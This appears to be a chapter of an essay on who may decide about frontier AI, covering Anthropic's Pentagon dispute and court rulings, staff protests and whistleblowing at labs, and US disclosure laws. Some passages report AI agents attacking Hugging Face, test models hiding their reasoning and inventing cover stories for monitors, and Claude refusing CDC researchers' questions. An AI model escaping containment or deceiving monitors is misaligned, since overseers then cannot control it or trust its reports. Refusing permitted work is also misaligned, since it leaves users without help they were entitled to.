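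## By what right does a lab head decide for everyone else?

Amodei has the power to decide whether Anthropic goes ahead, but that alone doesn't entitle him to decide for people outside the company. Nobody elected him, as he admitted to Cooper on *60 Minutes*, but nobody elects surgeons or bridge engineers either, and their mistakes can kill people. People must sometimes be able to gain the right to make such decisions without being elected, and a lab head may or may not have done so.

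### Five possible grounds

Suppose a lab has a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and the lab's head is thinking of selling it to anyone who wants it. A small water company with old computers has never bought anything from the lab. What would entitle the lab head to expose the water company to the risk of a break-in?

The lab's ownership of the model gives the lab head good grounds for withholding it but hardly any for releasing it. Owners have a strong right to keep what they own and a much weaker right to use it in ways that endanger others. A man who owns a tiger may refuse to lend it to anyone, but he may not walk it through a playground. Contracts don't justify releasing the model either, because they bind only the people who sign them, and the water company hasn't signed one.

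A lab head's expertise doesn't give him the right to decide for everyone else. A surgeon knows far more than the patient about an operation but still needs the patient's consent. Expertise does carry authority over narrower questions, such as whether a product works. If an engineer says a bridge won't bear lorries, she should usually have the last word on that, though not on whether the town needs a bridge.

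A lab head's good intentions may make him less likely to misuse the model. But the water company can't check them, his successor may not share them, and well-meaning people still make mistakes.

If the water company and everyone else at risk agreed to the release, the lab head would have the strongest justification for it. But he can't ask eight billion people, and if each could refuse, any one person could stop any technology. Societies usually settle for consent through representatives, who pass laws.

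An aircraft maker can point to a regulator that tested and approved its design. The people under the flight path never agreed to the risk, but the regulator weighed it on their behalf. When a lab head says that his release is legal, he usually means only that no law forbids it. Nobody has weighed the risk on behalf of the water company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside assessors would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

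### As much authority as he can get

William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, and in 2024 he wrote down what people should do when they face such decisions without a law to guide them. The first of his "Principles for the AGI Race" is to seek authority that is "as broad and legitimate" as circumstances allow. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a person can.)

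Saunders had started thinking about this when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models. The draft ranked risks up to "Critical", which meant a significant danger to humanity, but it didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model that reached that level. A senior executive asked the staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such a model unless it first reduced the risk. But the chief executive would decide whether the company had reduced it enough. He could overrule the internal safety group that advised him, and it wasn't clear what part, if any, outsiders would play.

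Readers of the essay doubted the first principle. One warned that a person who tries to answer to everybody ends up following only the simple principles everybody shares, and that companies that try to answer to "the public" tend to hide behind their press offices. He preferred to have a small group of trusted people watch closely, in a way outsiders can see, as auditors do. Another reader cared more about informing the people affected than about getting authority from them. Saunders conceded that he may have been too idealistic, and settled for asking whether a decision-maker is trying at all to answer to more people.

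These are good suggestions for making fewer mistakes. Five careful auditors may well catch errors that five million voters would miss. But the water company can't choose or dismiss the auditors, so their approval isn't the company's permission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei cites as an example of how AI companies can divide power, has the same limitation. It can restrain him, but the public has no say in who sits on it.

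Saunders's second principle is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He first suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms. A reader thought this would severely hamper many responsible people, and Saunders replaced the number with something like 95% confidence, allowing for bias, that an action does more good than harm.

The original figure is less extreme than it sounds. If a lab head overestimates the benefits of a release by a factor of three and underestimates the harm by the same factor, benefits that seem ten times as large as the harm are only about 1.1 times as large. Someone whose fortune depends on the answer could easily make both errors. Even if the benefits do outweigh the harm, they may go to the lab's customers while the water company bears the risk.

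### Who had a say over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model much like the one in the example. Claude Mythos Preview was so capable at cybersecurity that Amodei thought it could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone, but on 7 April it instead announced Project Glasswing, through which it would provide the model to defenders so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

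The fullest official account of whom Anthropic consulted is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit on another matter. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. It later gave government partners access, and it spent heavily on helping to secure critical software without charging its national security customers. On 17 April, Amodei discussed further cooperation with senior White House officials. News reports from around that time said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies' use of it.

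The officials heard about the plan before it took effect and could object, but no American law required Anthropic to get their approval. Saunders's readers recommended roughly this when they put informing people first. It also partly satisfies his own principle, since the officials worked for an elected government. Under a stricter reading, a public cybersecurity agency would have chosen who got the model first, rather than the seller.

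Anthropic didn't need much authority to keep Mythos Preview off the open market, because an owner may decline to sell. It needed more to decide who would get early access. Firms with early access could fix weaknesses in their software before criminals had similar tools. If Anthropic left out the firm that wrote a water company's software, the water company may have been worse off than its neighbours.

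Anthropic also couldn't avoid choosing. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers would have had it as well as defenders. If it had released it to no one, defenders would have gone without it while other labs built something similar. It could have asked the government to choose, but the government had no procedure for doing so, and waiting for one would have kept the model from defenders. Teller faced the same difficulty in 1945, when he declined to claim a say in the use of the bomb and so left the decision to people who had already made it.

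One of Saunders's readers suggested making this less paralysing by counting the harms a person causes and setting aside those he fails to prevent. Under that rule, releasing Mythos Preview to criminals would count heavily against Anthropic, and leaving some defenders without it would count much less. The rule fits the way ownership works, but it gets harder to apply once a company has decided to help some defenders and not others.

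### Two things Claude may not do

While Anthropic was briefing officials about Mythos Preview, it was suing the government over who could set limits on the military's use of its models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and couldn't change a model or switch it off after handing it over.

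That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

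Another quarrel, over Claude's use in a military operation overseas, made things worse. Press accounts identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about this use, but the California court found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made some comment to a software supplier. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

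On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If he didn't, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might compromise military systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

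President Trump replied more than an hour before the deadline with a post ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

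### Whose decision was it?

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said the choice did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Both were raising Cooper's question, but Trump had been elected and Hegseth worked for him.

Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only to know what Claude could safely do, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. His position on autonomous weapons was mostly a claim of expertise. Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, much as the engineer thinks her bridge won't bear lorries. The military could test that for itself, but it should give a lot of weight to a warning from the maker.

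Anthropic's argument about surveillance was more political. It said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the example of data that Americans share with private companies. The government can already buy this data in bulk, and AI could use it to work out the most private details of people's lives. He may be right that the law is out of date, but knowing how to build Claude gives him no special standing to say how much privacy Americans should have. The department's answer was incomplete too. If Congress never considered this kind of surveillance, calling it lawful means only that nobody has forbidden it. A lab head usually means no more than that when he says his release is legal. An elected government has a better claim than a company to act on matters the law doesn't cover, because voters can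 remove it, but they can't judge surveillance they don't know about.

Whether Anthropic claimed a veto depends on what it asked for. A company that declines to sell decides only about its own work. If it sells with fixed limits written in advance, it has more influence, but the customer can still go elsewhere. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A chief executive who ruled on military operations over the phone would be very hard to defend. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, though a general who needed a quick decision could interpret an offer to consider exceptions as a demand for such a role.

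The veto charge also holds only if the military had no other supplier, but Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included an agreed "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors sided with him. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google staff, writing in their personal capacities.

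So Anthropic was replaceable, like Glover's chemist, and its refusal probably did little to limit what the military could do with AI. The refusal was still expensive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. This is decent evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, but it doesn't settle who should decide.

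A government that has the right to decide can still decide badly. In a single meeting, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it, which is hard to make sense of. Weeks after he banned the company, an agency working for his department was reportedly deploying Mythos Preview. This helps explain why Amodei might refuse to take part, though it doesn't give him the right to run the military. People generally have to obey a legitimate law they think is mistaken, but they don't have to volunteer to help carry out every lawful policy. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to let the government compel companies, but Hegseth chose to punish Anthropic instead of using it. If he had used it and the courts had upheld the order, further refusal would have been disobedience, and Amodei would have needed a much stronger justification.

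### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. The courts considered the same facts but disagreed about why the government had acted.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | Section 3252, a military purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
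| **Who can create the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Outcome** | Anthropic won | The department won, by two judges to one |
| **Effect** | A permanent injunction against the broader designation | The department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts |

The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to retaliate against a critic. She also found that it hadn't given Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model.

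The D.C. Circuit didn't think the law required sabotage, because it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product in a way that disrupts its use. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks. RedState quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", but its intentions didn't matter under this law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority relied partly on an earlier incident in which Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented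 because she thought the law required malicious intent.

Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, the department could exclude any of these labs if it reasonably feared a refusal at a bad moment. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases would be stronger evidence if we also knew how many such rulings the court had let stand. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse wrote.

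In both rulings, the judges decided what the department could do to a company that refused to help, not whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Congress could settle that larger question, and Amodei has asked it to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and to stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk.

### If nobody else is deciding

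Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, responded to Amodei's September call for a slower pace by arguing that companies which profit from selling AI shouldn't be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts. "Companies produce, while governments have the duty of care," she wrote. She welcomed a slowdown but wanted governments to call for it, and to use the time to hire experts and set up an independent regulator. She thinks that if a company that can't control its agents is negligent, a government that does nothing commits a worse offence against the citizens who elected it.

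The labs reply that nobody else is making these decisions yet. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to change beyond recognition in that time. Somebody has to decide this month whether to release a model, and the lab head can.

The reply is true, but it justifies less than lab heads need. A woman who smells gas coming from her absent neighbour's flat may break in and turn it off, but she may not rent the flat out. Likewise, while there is no authority to act, a lab head has some right to prevent harm until there is one, and a duty to explain afterwards what he did. That right covers keeping Mythos Preview off the open market, but not exposing the water company to a new danger, since the lack of a regulator doesn't make the danger any more acceptable to the people who would suffer from it. He might answer that without his release a careless rival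 would do worse. That could in principle make the release an emergency measure too, but the argument depends on a comparison between labs that nobody can yet make with much confidence.

The reply is also less convincing from someone who helped to stop a public body from taking on the job. The original version of a 2024 California bill on AI safety would have created a Frontier Model Division, a public office that could have advised the state's attorney general but not imposed fines. Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove it, arguing that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm start-ups and innovation. Saunders thought the lobbying broke his first principle, because the division could have hired experts and spoken for the public. He thought a lab that wanted wider authority for its decisions would have tried to improve the division.

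Amodei argues in his defence that nobody knew in 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have made companies do useless work and miss the real risks. That is a fair objection to detailed rules, but a weak one to an advisory office, whose staff could have spent two years learning about the dangers. The office wouldn't have existed anyway, because the governor vetoed the whole bill. Anthropic has since drafted legislation for a much stronger body that could block the company's own models, and says it will spend substantial money supporting the proposal.

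## What can researchers inside an AI lab change?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within five days. A lab head can't train a model without staff, so if nearly all of them refuse to keep working, they can overturn almost any decision.

Those employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale might have fallen through without him. No frontier lab's staff have united like that to demand a slowdown. Employees who worry about safety have mostly acted alone or as a minority. They have refused tasks, raised objections with managers, signed letters, taken their concerns to outsiders or resigned.

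### Refusing a task, objecting to managers

In 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. That June, Bloomberg reported that managers had postponed the feature. The nine were influential engineers, and other staff took up their cause, so managers couldn't simply give the task to someone else. But the refusal only delayed the work. Google later built air-gapped systems, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

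Objecting to a manager is less risky than refusing, and it has sometimes worked. Saunders and his colleagues got OpenAI to promise limits on releasing its most dangerous models. In September 2026, OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after some of its researchers raised concerns. In both cases, staff objected to a particular plan that management could change without waiting for a rival to act.

Raising concerns inside a lab can also go badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo in 2023 that criticised the company's protection against spies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says managers told him the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Neither outsiders nor colleagues with similar concerns can tell who is right, so the case may discourage those colleagues from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is true.

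Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, to protect people who object, a lab should record each objection before it makes the decision and let only an outside supervisor see the objector's name. They compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop production without fear of punishment. Such a system works better for a specific fault that one person can point to, such as a skipped safety test, than for a researcher's belief that the whole lab should close.

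### From Project Maven to "Pacing the Frontier"

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out of it and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

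The Maven protest is still the clearest case of staff changing what their company builds. They asked for something Google could do by itself, and the contract was small for a company of that size. But other companies took over the work, which is consistent with the replaceability argument, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest, firing dozens of workers in April 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

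In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the letter "A Right to Warn", six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. They asked the companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They wanted the right to tell others about a danger and left those others to decide what to do.

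Two years later, lab staff asked the US government directly to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They made the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the 1,134 people who had signed at launch. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Fortune, 2026).

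The signatories wrote to the government because they didn't think their employers could provide those tools. A lab can't inspect its rivals, and competition law may forbid it from agreeing on a pace with them. Some signatories also thought the labs had no right to decide the pace. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that the pace of progress should be a democratic decision, and that the public can't make it without knowing what the labs are training and using internally.

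The letter demanded nothing of the labs, so they could easily support it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous. They may have feared online abuse or signed before they knew what their employer would say.

A count that thezvi reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, shows how support varied that evening.

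| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the totals include sales and office staff and many employees may not have seen the letter on its first day.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the signatories had played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it. thezvi answers that the organisers kept the wording vague to get more names. That worked, but it makes the total hard to interpret. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed although he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague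 Leo Gao signed because he thought survival depended on one. The list therefore doesn't show how many lab employees would support a slowdown next year.

### One researcher leaves and another stays

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI for most of three years. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety, and resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding by themselves whether to build superintelligence.

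Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon first took his concerns to his managers and considered a safety job, but concluded that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He told Mills (2026) in an interview, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was giving a forecast and an opinion about who should decide, and had no misconduct to report. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the word "whistleblower" because, as he sees it, he gave away no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

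Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He stayed in his job, and he puts the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% if governments and labs do nothing more to reduce it.

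Both men could have chosen well even if they agreed on the danger, because their jobs were different. Pretraining makes models more capable, so each good pretraining researcher who leaves slows that work a little, at least until the lab replaces him. Hubinger's team looks for ways models misbehave. If it finds one, the lab may delay a model. If the team then fixes the problem, the lab can release the model sooner, and Coxon's remark about complicity applies. Whether Hubinger should stay depends largely on how often his team's findings delay models and how often its fixes speed up their release, and Anthropic hasn't published figures that would settle this.

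In his essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended joining a lab despite such doubts. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He didn't believe that any private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, or that any lab had an adequate plan for dealing with it.

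Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he treated whether his own work there would do good as a separate question from whether the company does good overall. A good doctor, for example, can improve a badly run prison. Carlsmith thought that if somebody is going to decide how Claude behaves, he might help them do it better. He conceded that the ethics get complicated if the company as a whole does harm.

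Critics reply that many worried people have concluded that they should take the same well-paid, interesting job. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of safety researchers who get an offer would accept if joining were for the best, and that 70% would accept even if it weren't, because they want the job and can find a justification. Someone who is 50% confident that joining is for the best should become only about 56% confident after hearing that a thoughtful researcher has accepted. Hearing that twenty have accepted doesn't add much more, since they all face the same temptation and read one another's essays. Critics also say that besides joining or staying away, Carlsmith should have considered working against the lab, for example by lobbying for a treaty to restrain it.

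This objection weakens the evidence from what other people chose, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith's argument is wrong. A convenient conclusion can be true, and for someone whose friends all disapprove of AI companies, refusing to work for one may be the convenient choice. Useful evidence comes from what people do when their original reason for joining stops persuading them. Coxon left after four months, much as Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany wasn't building a bomb. Joe Benton, a member of Anthropic's safety team, moved to METR in late August, where he kept working on the problem without working for a lab.

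### Shares, secrets and narrow jobs

Labs pay researchers partly in shares, which the researchers receive in stages. At Anthropic the first shares arrive after six months. Coxon left two months before that and gave up all of his, though he kept his shares in OpenAI, which he was also attacking. Shares discourage people from leaving before the next batch arrives. They also give those who stay a reason to dislike anything that would lower the company's value, such as a long pause in training.

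OpenAI also once used shares to enforce silence. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the Vox article, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo's refusal changed a policy that affected hundreds of people, but only after a journalist made it public.

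Many employees also can't see enough to know what they should object to. Groves arranged the Manhattan Project that way on purpose, but in AI it often happens because the work is so finely divided. The Intercept reported in 2019 that some of Project Maven's image labellers were online gig workers who didn't know they were working for the Pentagon. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. Nobody had connected the evidence in May, so those engineers had no secret to reveal. By the time of the audit, the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

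### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, questioned OpenAI about this, and in May 2025 he and several senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. A matching bill is before the House. California already has a law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, which has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026.

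| | SB 53 (California, in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal, pending) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors working on AI |
| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own rules | A breach of federal law, a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, or a weakness that could let someone steal the technology |
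| **Whom they may tell** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or certain colleagues with power to investigate | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress or their managers |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. "A Right to Warn", which thirteen people signed, had called for such a channel, among other things. SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or posts on X.

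For most of his time at Anthropic, Coxon would probably not have counted as a protected employee under SB 53, because pretraining researchers build models rather than assess their risk. According to The Free Press Journal, he moved to safety research a week before he resigned. Even after that move, a general fear that the labs are going too fast would probably not be "specific" enough for SB 53. California's older whistleblower law covers ordinary employees who report a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but a lab can make a very dangerous decision without breaking any law. The federal bill would help more people, since even a contractor could report a danger to Congress when nobody had broken a rule. It would still do little for someone who objects that his employer should not be making the decision at all.

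New York's city council has been considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company pays after they report it, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The money could make up for some lost shares, but only if the company has broken a rule that carries a fine.

### What followed in companies, legislatures and the press

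Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed with him. Most of the change in the companies' thinking seems to have come before the resignation, although Hindustan Times credits Coxon with setting off worries that had been building. Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and took the title of his essay from it. Two days before the resignation, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In August, a source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about safety. Coxon may well have affected when Amodei published, but there is little sign that he changed what the labs did.

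But the attack and the staff's concerns are hard to separate, because someone inside OpenAI had to read the logs and persuade others to take them seriously. Managers who change course after an incident usually do so because employees have explained what it means, and those conversations rarely become public. So outsiders see the letters and resignations, which may matter less than a well-argued message to the head of research.

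The effect on lawmakers is easier to date but nearly as hard to prove. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the day after the resignation, Senator Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. He introduced it two weeks later. But he had been calling for AI regulation long before the resignation, so Coxon probably gave him an opportunity rather than changing his mind. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the resignation brought Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a safety-testing bill. It offers no evidence that they acted because of Coxon, and senators who disagree about AI rarely draft a bill together in four days. In October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council, whose speaker wanted to pass a package of AI bills,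 and asked for a slowdown in frontier AI development. President Trump was unmoved, and said in September that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president.

Coxon's clearest effect was on public attention. His announcement had more than 115 million views within two days, though that counts repeat views. Other researchers had already said most of what he told the public. Benton had left the same company less than two weeks earlier and gave a similar warning, but few people outside the field noticed. Coxon's story was simpler, his lost shares made it harder to accuse him of marketing, and a network of AI safety groups quickly spread his posts. Hubinger could confirm the warning only because he had stayed, and his reply probably helped too, since Anthropic could hardly dismiss Coxon as a crank when its own head of alignment agreed with him.

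By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). In tests, the models had been hard to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first. Nobody outside the labs knows how many people hold each view, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

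Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and cited its delay in pretraining. A spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company is also responsible for how it trains and uses a model itself. This is a good response to people who think withholding models from release would solve the problem, but it also strengthens the case of the employees who want training to stop.

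A lab head could grant their demand without a new law or a rival's consent, unlike the one in *Pacing the Frontier*. If he refused, they could stop doing the work. About 5,000 people at Anthropic would have to join to match the share of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023, roughly nine times as many as signed the July letter at launch. A much smaller group could still cause a delay if it included the people who know how to run pretraining, since nine engineers were enough to hold up Google's air gap. Everyone who took part would risk their job and unvested shares, and they'd need to be fairly sure of one another before they began.

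## Which AI decisions do laws and agreements now take out of the labs' hands?

If the head of a frontier lab decided in December 2026 to keep training a model that many of his staff thought they couldn't control, the staff could stop him by refusing to work, but no American official could stop him under any law written for AI. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported "no new laws, no real enforcement".

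Most of labs' legal duties are to publish or report something. An audit goes further because an outsider checks whether the lab's account is true. In both cases, the lab head still makes the decision. That would change only if the lab head needed someone's permission or an official could order them to stop.

### What American labs have to report

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Such a lab must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a safety report with each new model and, usually every three months, send a state office a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek up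 to $1 million for each violation, but no state official can order the lab not to go ahead with a model.

A lab must follow its own framework, so a promise to pause becomes legally binding if the lab includes it in that framework. But the lab can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may also discourage such promises, because a lab head who wants to stay free to decide later is better off promising little.

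New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden a lab to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and the ban disappeared. Illinois has a third law, SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. (Two other California bills were also about checking. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have given some legal protection to developers whose models a state-approved private body had certified, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state.)

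The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order suggesting that labs share their latest models with the government for a 30-day review before release, Semafor reported. A lab can decline the review or release the model despite the reviewers' objections. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei, Altman and Musk, signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord carries no penalty, though a company that falsely told its customers it was complying might face a charge of deception. A company could avoid that charge by making no claims about its compliance.

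Even disclosure requirements have powerful opponents. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill to make large labs publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

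### Europe and China

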